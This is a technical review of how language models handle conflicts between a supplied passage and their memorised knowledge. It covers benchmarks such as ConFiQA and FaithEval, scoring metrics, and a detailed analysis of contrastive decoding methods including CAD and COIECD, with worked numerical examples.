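# Activation steering, contrastive decoding and preference tuning as ways to make language models follow their context

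## What it means for a model to follow its context, and how this is measured

A language model can answer a question from its memory or from a passage supplied with the question. Its memory, also called parametric knowledge, is the information that training stored in its weights, which it can state when given only the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common arrangement, a search system fetches the passage and the model should answer from it. The passage and the model's memory usually agree. When they support different answers, there is a knowledge conflict, and a model that answers as the passage says is context-faithful. Researchers have tried to make models more context-faithful by changing token scores during generation, retraining the weights, or adding a vector to the model's internal state.

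In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a one-sentence passage stating that Brian Niccol is the CEO of Starbucks, then asked it who the CEO was. The model answered that "Kevin Johnson is the CEO of Starbucks, not Brian Niccol", and added that Niccol runs the restaurant chain Chipotle. Both claims had once been true, but Niccol moved to Starbucks in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The reply rejects Niccol by name, which shows that the model processed the passage but overrode it.

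### Faithful and correct

The faithful answer in the Starbucks case is also true, but a faithful answer can be false when the passage is wrong. If a passage claims that wood is magnetic, a model that repeats the claim is faithful but mistaken, and it would have to depart from the passage to be correct. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes factual hallucinations, which depart from established knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the supplied text.

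Whether faithfulness is desirable depends on the passage and the task. The passage is a better source than the model's memory for facts that have changed since training, and for private information, such as a firm's price list, about which the model has no useful knowledge. In other tasks, the user wants to learn what a document states, whether or not it is true. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) name reading comprehension and information extraction as examples in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*.

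Following the context is a fault when the text is false, and *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) scores it as one. The benchmark provides a true passage, a false passage and a passage that lacks the answer for each of 3,629 questions about dated news events, and it counts a response as correct only if the response is true. On events from before its training cutoff, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 adopted the false passage's answer 42.7% of the time when the prompt told it to go with whatever it believed correct. That rate rose to 74.8% when the prompt asked it to check the passage but also to treat the passage as the primary basis for its decision. A benchmark of context-faithfulness would have counted this rise as an improvement. With true passages, the checking prompt lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because GPT-5.1 declined to answer.

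Sometimes the passage doesn't contain the answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a passage that says only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, paired with a question about whether he founded Microsoft. They count "I don't know" as the faithful response, and GPT-3.5 answered yes. Their standard is surely right for a tool that must ground every statement in its documents, but "yes" seems more sensible for a general assistant. Abstaining when the passage lacks the answer is a separate skill from following the passage when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and a method can improve one without affecting the other.

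### Token scores and the residual stream

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. A token t with logit z_t gets probability exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. We write p_ctx for the next-token probabilities when the model is run on the question with the passage, and p_pri for those when it is run on the question alone.

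An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose the reply so far reads "The CEO of Starbucks is". Without the passage, the model gives "Kevin" a probability of 0.60 and "Brian" 0.01. With the passage, "Kevin" falls to 0.45 and "Brian" rises to 0.40. The passage makes "Brian" forty times as likely, but a model that always picks the most probable token still writes "Kevin". The difference log p_ctx − log p_pri, which is about 3.7 for "Brian" and −0.3 for "Kevin", measures the passage's influence, while p_ctx alone does not. Contrastive decoders use this difference.

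To compute the logits, the model passes a vector, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers at every token position. Each layer adds to this vector twice. First, its attention heads add information from earlier positions, which is how the content of the passage reaches the place where the answer begins. Then a feed-forward network (MLP) adds a vector computed from the current position alone. In symbols, a layer turns x into x′ = x + attention, and then into x′ + MLP(x′). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits. Anand and colleagues work with this final position because its vector combines information from the passage with information stored in the model's weights. Since layers only add to the stream, an experimenter can also change it by adding a vector.

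### How the benchmarks manufacture a conflict

Real changes such as the one at Starbucks are scarce, and each new model has learned more of them in training, so benchmark builders invent conflicts between the context and what the model has learned.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) took questions and passages from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, and replaced the answer with a different one wherever it appeared in the passage. For example, a passage about the First World War was changed to state that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. In the standard version, the new answer is of the same type as the original, such as a person for a person or a date for a date. Later work calls the resulting dataset NQ-Swap. In a hand-graded sample, 84% of the substitutions were fluent, compared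 with 98% of the original passages. A reader identified the new answer as correct in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the original answers, so even a perfectly faithful model would miss some items.

Swapping the answer in a passage creates a conflict only if the model had already learned the original answer. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Zhou and colleagues were stricter and required the model to answer correctly without a passage.

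FaithEval's counterfactual task uses newly written passages rather than word replacement. Ming and colleagues took about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong option. In one example, the passage claims that wood is magnetic, so a faithful model asked why a branch floats on water must choose magnetism over buoyancy. The prompt tells the model to use only the information in the context, and a response passes if it mentions the passage's answer.

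The benchmark that matters most for comparing the three families of methods is ConFiQA, which Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, assembled from Wikidata, a public database of facts in the form subject, relation, object. They chose subjects from heavily visited Wikipedia pages so that models would have strong memories of them. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words around each true fact, and a script then replaced the object with a false one of the same type. There are three subsets of 6,000 items each:

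- QA asks about one fact, and that fact is false. A passage places Kyiv in South America, and the question is which continent Kyiv is in.
- MR (multi-hop reasoning) chains two to four facts, of which one is false. A passage says that the Indian film *Gully Boy* comes from the United States; the question asks for the currency of its country of origin, and the dollar really is the American currency.
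- MC (multi-conflicts) also chains two to four facts, and all of them are false.

Bi and colleagues' main example of an MC item asks for the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore, England's captain at the 1966 World Cup, holds citizenship. The memory answer is Charles III, because Moore's country is the United Kingdom. In the altered passage, Moore is a "renowned American former footballer" and the United States "is led by President Željko Komšić", who is in reality a Bosnian politician, so the passage's answer is Komšić. But a model can also take the false citizenship from the passage, use memory for the next step and name the real American president, which matches neither of the item's two answers. Longer chains allow more such mixtures.

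The script that altered the passages left errors in them. The altered Moore passage has the American team winning the 1966 World Cup. In the *Gully Boy* passage, the film is "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the script matched the word "in" as an abbreviation of India. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such incoherence explains much of the resistance to context that older studies found, since models follow fluent false passages far more readily. The argument rests on a comparison of earlier papers, not a direct test, but it is a good reason not to read ConFiQA scores as the rates at which models follow natural documents.

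### Scoring the responses

Three numbers recur in this literature. The context-answer rate (Ps) is the share of responses that give the passage's answer. The memory-answer rate (Po) is the share that give the original, memorised answer. The reluctance ratio (MR) is

MR = Po / (Po + Ps),

and lower is more context-faithful. The letters MR unfortunately also name a ConFiQA subset; below, "MR subset" means the questions and "reluctance ratio" the score.

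In a made-up example with twenty questions, a model gives the passage's answer to ten (Ps = 50%), the memorised answer to six (Po = 30%), and something else to four. Its reluctance ratio is 6/16, or 37.5%. After a modification, the model gives the passage's answer to nine, the memorised answer to three, and something else to eight. The reluctance ratio improves to 3/12, or 25%, even though the model follows the passage less often than before. Because the ratio excludes every response that matches neither answer, a method can lower it by making the model vague, evasive or incoherent.

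The reluctance ratio can fall even when a model follows its context less often. When Bi and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a more elaborate prompt, its ratio on the QA subset fell from 55.3% to 48.2%, but the share of context-faithful answers also fell, from 35.8% to 32.7%. The share of responses that gave neither the context's answer nor the original one rose from about 20% to 37%. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mislead because the model may never have known the original answer. Anyone who quotes the ratio should also report Ps and Po.

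Ps also has a weakness, because a program usually computes it by searching the response for the answer string, and "J.R.R. Tolkien, not Hikaru Nakamura" contains both strings. On altered Natural Questions passages, Llama-3-8B scored a Ps of 60.7% and a Po of 69.5%, which add up to 130%. Bi and colleagues therefore use a stricter version for ConFiQA, Pc, which leaves out responses that negate the passage's answer or also give the original one. Anand and colleagues also exclude explicit negations from their Ps.

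Some papers also report two older measures, exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of responses that are identical to the reference answer, apart from trivial differences such as punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for overlap. In question answering, it is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that occur in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the response. Exact match is of little use for wordy models. Llama-3-8B scores 0.0% on ConFiQA's QA subset because it replies in sentences.

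### The prompt that every method has to beat

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to reword the prompt. Zhou and colleagues proposed presenting the passage as somebody's opinion. The prompt reads *Bob said*, followed by the passage in quotation marks, and the question ends with *in Bob's opinion?* They reasoned that a model may answer a factual question from memory but needs the passage to answer a question about Bob's opinion. The opinion-and-instruction prompt adds an explicit instruction to use the text. On altered Natural Questions passages, it raised the Ps of GPT-3.5 from 59.0% to 79.1% and cut the reluctance ratio from 35.2% to 9.1%. Part of the gain may come from the changed question, since a model can report that Bob thinks Niccol runs Starbucks without asserting that he does.

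Anand and colleagues measured three untreated open models on ConFiQA with and without this prompt, using 1,500 questions from each subset. Their plain prompt already included the instruction to answer "according to the given context", so a missing instruction does not explain the low scores in the plain rows.

| Model | Prompt | Ps on QA (%) | Ps on MR subset (%) | Ps on MC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
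| Llama-3.1-8B | plain | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinion-and-instruction | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 |
| Mistral-7B | plain | 58.9 | 29.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-7B | opinion-and-instruction | 66.3 | 42.0 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | plain | 47.3 | 37.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | opinion-and-instruction | 64.0 | 52.1 | 50.6 |

Adding a few words to the prompt doubles Llama-3.1-8B's score on single-fact questions. A method that needs training data or extra computation should therefore be judged against the second row of each pair, since a gain over the plain prompt alone proves little. However, the longer prompt does not always help. In Bi and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B gave fewer faithful answers with their version of it.

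### How faithful are current models without treatment?

In 2024, Bi and colleagues found that the strongest models were the least faithful to their context. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, gave the context-faithful answer to 12.1% of QA items, 8.1% of the MR subset and 1.6% of MC, while the much weaker Llama-2-7B managed 61.5% on QA. They suggested that faithfulness declines as models grow and training improves. The table above is evidence against size as the cause, since Llama-3.1-70B beats the smaller model in its family on all three subsets with the plain prompt.

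Newer closed models behave differently, at least on simpler material. Jeripity Venkata put a single false sentence in front of each of 450 questions, with no instruction about which source to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had first given its own answer in an earlier turn, the rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0%. Instructions had the largest effect. On a sample of 100 questions, five models followed the false document essentially every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time and the open model DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Without any document, the five models had answered only 40% to 62% of the 450 questions correctly, so for many questions they had no correct answer in memory for the false sentence to override. Still, the two leading models followed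 the false sentence almost as often on the best-known facts.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested only facts that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, reliably got right without a passage. Pooled across models, most responses still gave the passage's wrong answer on every dataset except FaithEval, whose claims may be too absurd to persuade. Only about a third of responses told the reader that there was a conflict, and Ps and Po do not measure whether a response does this.

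Models can defer almost perfectly to one plain sentence, but evidently not to every kind of document. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet faithfully reported only 66.7% of documents that contradicted its knowledge, and 10.3% when prompted to reason step by step first, often because it treated the document as parody or a thought experiment.

GPT-4o's 12.1% is therefore not a reliable measure of how models perform today, and results on one-sentence passages do not show that the problem is solved. Jeripity Venkata's questions differ from ConFiQA's, so the two sets of figures do not form a trend. The methods need access to token scores, weights or activations, which providers of closed models do not fully give. The evidence on these methods thus comes from open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and the table shows that those models have plenty of room for improvement.

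## How COIECD contrasts predictions with and without the passage

Contrastive decoding changes the scores from which the decoder picks each token, but not the prompt or the weights. At every step, it runs the model with the passage to get p_ctx and without it to get p_pri, then combines the two into a new score. COIECD (contextual information-entropy constraint decoding) builds on context-aware decoding (CAD), a simpler method that applies this contrast to every token, but applies it to only some tokens.

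### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the open model LLaMA a passage stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups the country had won. The model answered "Two", which had been right until 2022. Their remedy, CAD, gives each token the score

score = (1 + alpha) log p_ctx − alpha log p_pri

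and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The formula is easier to read as log p_ctx + alpha (log p_ctx − log p_pri). This is the usual score plus a bonus for tokens that the passage made more likely, or minus a penalty for tokens that it made less likely. The contrast strength alpha sets the size of the adjustment, and alpha = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

At alpha = 1, CAD gives its highest score to the token with the largest p_ctx² / p_pri. With the invented Starbucks numbers from earlier, this ratio is about 0.34 for "Kevin" (0.45² / 0.60) and 16 for "Brian" (0.40² / 0.01), so CAD writes "Brian" where ordinary decoding writes "Kevin".

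Shi and colleagues used alpha = 1 for knowledge conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. On NQ-Swap, the altered Natural Questions passages, CAD raised the exact match of LLaMA-30B from 9.6% to 37.7% and that of GPT-Neo-20B from 16.1% to 36.8%. FLAN-T5-11B, which was tuned to follow instructions, started at 73.0% and gained only 4.1 points. In another test, MemoTrap, the model is told to complete a well-known proverb with a changed ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early". LLaMA-30B did this 25.8% of the time with ordinary decoding and 50.6% with CAD. In the OPT model family, the gains on both conflict tests grew with model size.

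CAD also raised LLaMA-30B's exact match on the unaltered Natural Questions passages from 23.8% to 34.0%. Those passages had no planted conflicts, so some of the benefit for older, untuned models may have little to do with overriding memorized answers. CAD lowered the score of FLAN-T5-11B, which had been trained on Natural Questions, from 85.5% to 82.5%.

CAD can do damage when the passage and the model's memory already agree. Suppose the answer they share has a probability of 0.95 without the passage and 0.97 with it. Its score, p_ctx² / p_pri, is about 0.99. If the passage also raises a stray word from 0.00005 to 0.01, that word scores 0.01² / 0.00005 = 2, and CAD chooses it even though the model gave it a 1% chance with the passage. This happens because CAD's bonus depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is largest for tokens that were almost impossible without the passage.

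*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets the contrast strength alpha at each step to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p_pri and p_ctx, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is close to ordinary decoding when the two predictions are nearly the same, and close to CAD at alpha = 1 when they barely overlap.

### How COIECD picks the tokens to contrast

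Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, tried to detect conflicts token by token. They hypothesized that the uncertainty of a model's predictions stays within a narrow band while it writes fluently, and that each word of natural text is about as surprising as the average word drawn from the model's predictions at that point. They argued that if a passage agrees with what the model has learned, the model could have written it, so reading it should barely change these quantities. A large change would indicate a conflict.

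To turn this into a procedure, COIECD computes the information content of every token in the vocabulary,

I = −log p_ctx.

The value of I is low for a token that the model expects, given the passage, and high for a surprising one. With natural logarithms, I is 0.69 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01.

Next comes the entropy of the prediction without the passage,

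H = −Σ p_pri log p_pri,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is the average information content of the next token. It is near zero when the model is sure of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many.

The difference I − H is what Yuan and colleagues call the information-entropy shift. Their proof that it should be small in the absence of conflict is short. The second hypothesis keeps I close to the entropy with the passage, the first keeps that entropy close to H, and so I can't be far from H. The proof doesn't supply a number for "far", however, so the method uses relative limits. It applies softmax to the shifts of all tokens, which gives each token a value d between 0 and 1, and it sets two bounds with a parameter lambda between 0 and 1:

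upper bound = lambda × (largest d in the vocabulary)

lower bound = (1 / lambda) × (smallest d in the vocabulary)

The one exception is that the lower bound becomes zero if only one token lies below it. Yuan and colleagues justify this by saying that a model with one strong candidate is confident, and that confidence indicates there is no conflict.

Tokens between the two bounds form the unflagged set, and COIECD treats the rest as signs of conflict. The two groups have different scoring rules:

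unflagged: log p_pri + alpha (log p_ctx − log p_pri)

flagged: log p_ctx + alpha (log p_ctx − log p_pri)

COIECD uses the same bonus for flagged and unflagged tokens but starts from different predictions. For flagged tokens, it starts from the prediction with the passage, because the passage should take priority there. For unflagged tokens, it starts from the prediction without the passage, so that the model relies more on its memory in case the passage is incomplete. The main experiments all use lambda = 0.25 and alpha = 1.

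### What the printed equations imply

The experiments use alpha = 1. At this setting, log p_pri cancels out of the unflagged rule, leaving log p_ctx, which is ordinary decoding with the passage. Unflagged tokens therefore rely on memory no more than they would in an untreated model. The flagged rule becomes 2 log p_ctx − log p_pri, which is CAD's score at the same alpha. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* and note that, of the four contrastive decoders they compare, only COIECD uses two strengths within a single step.

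The test that separates the two groups also simplifies. H has the same value for every token, and softmax ignores a constant that all its inputs share, so the entropy drops out. Softmax applied to −log p_ctx then gives each token a value d proportional to 1 / p_ctx. The smallest d belongs to the token with the highest p_ctx, and a token falls below the lower bound exactly when

p_ctx > lambda × (highest p_ctx in the vocabulary).

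With lambda = 0.25, a token qualifies if its probability p_ctx is more than a quarter of the top token's. The top token always qualifies. If no other token does, the exception for a single token applies and COIECD leaves the leading candidates unchanged. If at least one other token qualifies, COIECD applies CAD's score to all the qualifying tokens, including the top one.

The upper bound applies to tokens whose p_ctx is less than four times that of the least likely token in the whole vocabulary. These are so improbable that the choice of rule should almost never affect the output. An ablation by Yuan and colleagues is consistent with this. They sampled answers from the COIECD distribution in three ways, using Llama-2-13B on Natural Questions. Removing the upper bound lowered exact match by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Removing the lower bound lowered it by 2.0 to 4.2 points, almost to the scores of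 the model without COIECD.

COIECD's test for conflict does not use p_pri, the model's prediction from memory. It depends only on how uncertain the model is after reading the passage. That uncertainty may come from a conflict, but the model may equally be unsure whether to begin its answer with "Paris" or "The", and COIECD would contrast those two tokens as well. The theory about entropy motivated the method, but in the equations as printed it does not affect which tokens get the contrast.

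This follows from the printed equations, and software can differ from the paper that describes it. Two things suggest that the equations are right. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, repeats the two scoring rules unchanged. A remark in the 2024 paper's appendix also supports the equations, though the remark itself appears to be mistaken.

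According to that remark, COIECD turns into CAD when lambda = 1 and alpha = 1. By the equations it should turn into ordinary decoding. With lambda = 1, a token would need a higher p_ctx than the top token to fall below the lower bound, which is impossible, and the upper bound excludes nothing either. Every token is then unflagged and keeps its ordinary score. The results that Yuan and colleagues report for different parameter values agree with the equations:

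| Setting on Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B, exact match (%) | Llama-2-13B, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 44.64 | 46.48 |
| COIECD, lambda = 1, alpha = 1 | 44.64 | 46.48 |
| CAD | 45.08 | 46.79 |
| COIECD, lambda = 1, alpha = 1.5 | 45.08 | 46.79 |

The last two rows match because, at alpha = 1.5, the unflagged rule becomes 1.5 log p_ctx − 0.5 log p_pri, which is CAD with a contrast strength of 0.5. This seems to have been the strength of the CAD baseline on Natural Questions, half of what COIECD applies to its flagged tokens. As lambda approaches zero, every token passes the test and gets CAD's score, so COIECD becomes CAD at the same alpha. The appendix places this at the opposite end of the lambda scale.

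In the same results, alpha matters much more than lambda. With alpha fixed at 1, moving lambda between 0.1 and 1 changes the exact match of Llama-2-13B by less than one point. With lambda fixed at 0.25, lowering alpha from 1 to 0.5 reduces exact match from 47.4% to 36.5%. At alpha = 0.5, an unflagged token's score is the average of log p_ctx and log p_pri. Memory therefore counts for these tokens, as the design intended, but the answers get much worse.

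### Two worked examples

CAD and COIECD can choose different tokens when the passage makes its answer much more likely but still not the most likely. The table shows an example with invented numbers. Each weight is the exponential of a token's score at alpha = 1, and the decoder picks the token with the larger weight.

| Candidate | p_pri | p_ctx | CAD weight | COIECD weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
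| Case A: memory answer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Case A: passage answer | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Case B: memory answer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Case B: passage answer | 0.001 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

In case A, without either method, the model gives the answer from memory, which has a probability of 0.50 against 0.40 for the passage answer. The passage answer therefore has 80% of the top token's probability, well above the cutoff of a quarter, so COIECD contrasts both candidates exactly as CAD does, and both methods switch to the passage answer.

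In case B, the model gives its memory answer a much higher probability. The passage makes its own answer a hundred times as likely, raising it from 0.001 to 0.10, compared with an eightfold rise in case A. CAD responds to that ratio and switches to the passage's answer, and would do so narrowly even at alpha = 0.5. COIECD does not treat the passage's answer as a close rival, because 0.10 is only 12% of the memory answer's 0.85, so it leaves the scores alone and gives the memory answer.

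Case B is a plain knowledge conflict, and COIECD misses it because the model is confident. The exception for a single strong candidate assumes that if the model is confident after reading the passage, its answer must agree with the passage. But the confidence may come from knowledge learned in training that outweighs the passage, which is when a context-faithful decoder has the most to correct. The same exception prevents the stray-word problem, since a word with probability 0.01 never gets a bonus when the answer has probability 0.97.

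The cut-off is also abrupt. Suppose adding the passage lowers the memory answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.78 and raises the passage answer's from 0.001. If the passage answer reaches 0.19, COIECD ignores it. If it reaches 0.21, it crosses the quarter mark, its weight jumps from 0.19 to about 44, and it wins easily.

COIECD also usually has only one chance to correct an answer. It applies its test at every token, but both runs of the model, with and without the passage, continue from the text written so far. Once the decoder has written "Kevin", the passage's answer is no longer a likely continuation, and the model will probably finish the name with high confidence.

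Wang and colleagues give a real example that resembles case B. They asked Llama-3-70B how many steps the CN Tower has. The passage mentions 1,776 steps to the main deck and a higher figure for the platform above it, and the reference answer is 2,579. The model answered 1,776 without the passage, and gave the same answer with it under both ordinary decoding and COIECD, which they say "fails to detect the conflict". CAD produced a sentence about a police officer who had climbed the tower in under eight minutes. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, since the model may have taken 1,776 from the passage. But it shows the typical error of each method, which is failing to act for COIECD and producing irrelevant text for CAD.

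### The original experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested COIECD on unaltered passages from Natural Questions, SQuAD (questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning). They also tested it on a set they call Counterfacts, whose passages were altered using the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues. The models were Llama-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, in two sizes each and none larger than 13 billion parameters.

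They counted an item in each unaltered set as non-conflicting if the model answered it correctly without the passage, and as conflicting if it didn't. This is a loose definition of conflict, because a model also fails when it has never learned an answer, and then there is no memory for the passage to contradict. By this rule, 77% of Natural Questions was conflicting for Llama-2-13B and 99% for OPT-6.7B, probably mostly because the models hadn't learned the answers. Only the altered passages reliably test whether a decoder can make a model follow the passage over an answer it has learned, and even they include questions whose original answer the model may never have learned.

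The table gives the results for Llama-2-13B. The figures are exact match, except for StrategyQA, where they are accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary decoding (%) | CAD (%) | COIECD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfacts (altered passages) | 61.67 | 68.76 | 68.30 |
| Natural Questions, conflicting | 38.45 | 40.53 | 39.88 |
| Natural Questions, non-conflicting | 73.05 | 67.50 | 72.37 |
| SQuAD, conflicting | 48.78 | 51.64 | 51.95 |
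| SQuAD, non-conflicting | 80.50 | 78.53 | 80.69 |
| StrategyQA, conflicting | 57.36 | 77.31 | 80.29 |
| StrategyQA, non-conflicting | 96.54 | 89.33 | 90.80 |

COIECD gained 6.6 points on altered passages, almost as much as CAD. On the Natural Questions items that the model already knew, CAD lost 5.6 points and COIECD only 0.7. This is the best evidence for COIECD, because it kept nearly all of CAD's gain and avoided most of the harm. The results also suggest that conflicts like case B were uncommon in this test, since otherwise CAD would have beaten COIECD by more on Counterfacts. This may not hold for models with stronger memories, and in Wang and colleagues' later tests, COIECD's results on altered passages were much closer to those of ordinary decoding than to CAD's.

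COIECD's gains on real conflicts were small. It added 1.4 points on the conflicting Natural Questions items, and over the whole set it scored 47.42%, against 46.48% for ordinary decoding and 46.79% for CAD. Even these margins may be inflated, because Yuan and colleagues appear to have chosen lambda and alpha on the same questions they used for the comparison. They tried different values on Natural Questions, and the best score in that trial is the same 47.42% that they report as the main result.

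The protection fails on StrategyQA, where accuracy on items that the model had right without the passage fell from 96.54% to 90.80%. The equations suggest that this happens because, with only two possible answers, the second will often have more than a quarter of the first one's probability, which triggers the contrast. Suppose the passage makes the model less certain of the correct answer, "true", lowering its probability from 0.90 to 0.70 and raising that of "false" from 0.10 to 0.30. The model still favours "true", but the weights are 0.70² / 0.90, or 0.54, for "true" and 0.30² / 0.10, or 0.90, for "false", so COIECD answers "false".

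The same arithmetic makes the large gain on the conflicting StrategyQA items less impressive. These are by definition the items that the model gets wrong from memory. When there are two options, any push away from the memory answer is a push towards the correct one, and on the non-conflicting items it is a push towards the wrong one. The fair measure is the score over all items, which rose from 81.09% to 85.76%. That is a real improvement, but CAD reached 85.50% without any conflict test. (The figures for the two subsets, weighted by their size, would give COIECD 86.7%, so at least one of the published StrategyQA numbers must be slightly off.)

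Results for the other models were more mixed. On Counterfacts, CAD lowered FLAN-T5-3B's score from 74.56% to 68.23%, while COIECD raised it to 77.60%. With the larger FLAN-T5-11B, COIECD lowered the score on the non-conflicting Natural Questions items by 7.9 points, a bigger drop than CAD caused with Llama-2-13B. OPT-6.7B gained 10.3 points on Natural Questions as a whole. The contrast may have displaced bad guesses or made the answers short enough to match the reference exactly. It can hardly have corrected well-established memories, because the model could answer fewer than 1% of the questions from memory.

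Yuan and colleagues also varied the share of conflicting items in the test data, once with real passages and once with altered ones. With altered passages, CAD scored far below ordinary decoding when there were no conflicts and improved as their share rose, but it did not recover in this way with real passages. They concluded that performance on counterfactual data alone can't establish how good a decoding method is, a caution that also applies to their own Counterfacts result.

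All these tests supplied a passage that contained the answer. In a more realistic test, Yuan and colleagues used the top result from the DPR search system, which often lacks the answer, and kept only questions that Llama-2-13B could not answer without a passage. Exact match was 16.80% with ordinary decoding and 16.84% with COIECD, while F1 fell slightly, from 22.93% to 22.88%. If the set was about as large as their other conflicting subset of Natural Questions, roughly 3,000 items, the difference in exact match is about one question. CAD scored 16.23%, below ordinary decoding. When they removed irrelevant passages with an oracle, which no real system has, COIECD's advantage over ordinary decoding grew to 0.9 points (35.82% against 34.92%). The filtering itself raised scores by 18 to 19 points with either decoder, and better retrieval doesn't require a second run of the model for every token,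 as COIECD does.

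## Contrastive decoding when the passage is ordinary or wrong

A deployed system has no label that marks a passage as true, outdated or false. Many passages will agree with what the model already knows, so a decoder that improves answers when the two conflict can still do net harm if it worsens answers when they agree. Yuan and colleagues reported that COIECD lowered Llama-2-13B's score by less than a point on Natural Questions items that the model already knew. Two 2026 studies of COIECD on other models got very different results. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly halved Llama3-8B's score on questions where memory and passage both had the right answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, measured an average loss of only 1.9 points on ordinary passages across six models.

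### One formula for the contrastive decoders

Jiang and colleagues' analysis starts from a "power family" of decoders, which gives each token the weight

weight = p_pri^(1 − tau) × p_ctx^tau

and divides by the sum of all weights to get probabilities. The parameter tau sets how far the decoder moves from memory towards the passage. At tau = 0 it uses memory alone, and at tau = 1 it is ordinary decoding with the passage. Values in between (interpolation) give a compromise. Above 1 (extrapolation), the exponent on p_pri is negative, so the formula divides by the probability from memory and pushes the prediction past p_ctx, away from what the model would have written without the passage.

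CAD sets tau to 1 + alpha, which is 2 at the usual alpha of 1. COIECD uses tau = alpha for unflagged tokens and 1 + alpha for flagged ones, so at alpha = 1 it switches between 1 and 2. AdaCAD varies tau between 1 and 2 according to how much the two predictions differ. At these settings, all three methods keep tau at 1 or above, so they cannot move the model back towards its memory when the passage is false.

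The effect of tau is easiest to see by comparing two tokens, a and b. Let L_pri be the log of p_pri(a) / p_pri(b), and L_ctx the same for p_ctx. The log-odds under the power family are then

L(tau) = (1 − tau) L_pri + tau L_ctx = L_ctx + (tau − 1)(L_ctx − L_pri).

This is a straight line through L_pri at tau = 0 and L_ctx at tau = 1. Interpolation stays between those two values, while extrapolation continues in the same direction without limit.

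One of Jiang and colleagues' test passages claims that John Adams was the first president of the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Washington a probability of 0.80 and Adams 0.02 without the passage, and 0.30 and 0.60 with it. The odds are then 40 to 1 for Washington at tau = 0, 2 to 1 for Adams at tau = 1, and 160 to 1 for Adams at tau = 2. The two answers are equally likely at a tau of about 0.84, and any decoder that stays below this value answers correctly.

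Raising the odds in favour of "Adams" from 2:1 to 160:1 makes no difference to a decoder that always picks the most probable token, because it writes "Adams" either way. Extrapolation changes that decoder's answer only when the false passage lowers the probability of the remembered answer but leaves it the most probable. If the passage had left Washington at 0.50 and Adams at 0.30, ordinary decoding would still have been right. At tau = 2, the weights are 0.50² / 0.80, or 0.31, for Washington and 0.30² / 0.02, or 4.5, for Adams, so CAD would choose Adams. COIECD would make the same mistake, because Adams has more than a quarter of Washington's probability and COIECD therefore applies the contrast to both tokens.

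### How contrast changes the length of an answer

The same rule determines when an answer ends, because a model ends its answer by producing a special stop token. Suppose the model has just written the correct answer, "Sudan". Without the passage, stopping has a probability of 0.80 and continuing with "has" 0.05. The passage contains a sentence that begins "Sudan has", so including it changes these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30. Ordinary decoding stops. At tau = 2, stopping has a weight of 0.60² / 0.80 = 0.45 and "has" a weight of 0.30² / 0.05 = 1.8, so the model continues. COIECD also continues, because the probability of "has" is close enough to that of stopping to trigger its contrast.

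Jiang and colleagues saw this when they asked Llama3-8B which country has the most pyramids. It answered "Sudan" at tau = 0.75 but copied a whole sentence of the passage at tau = 2. Qwen2.5-7B made the opposite error, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate. CAD has the same stray-word problem in agreement cases.

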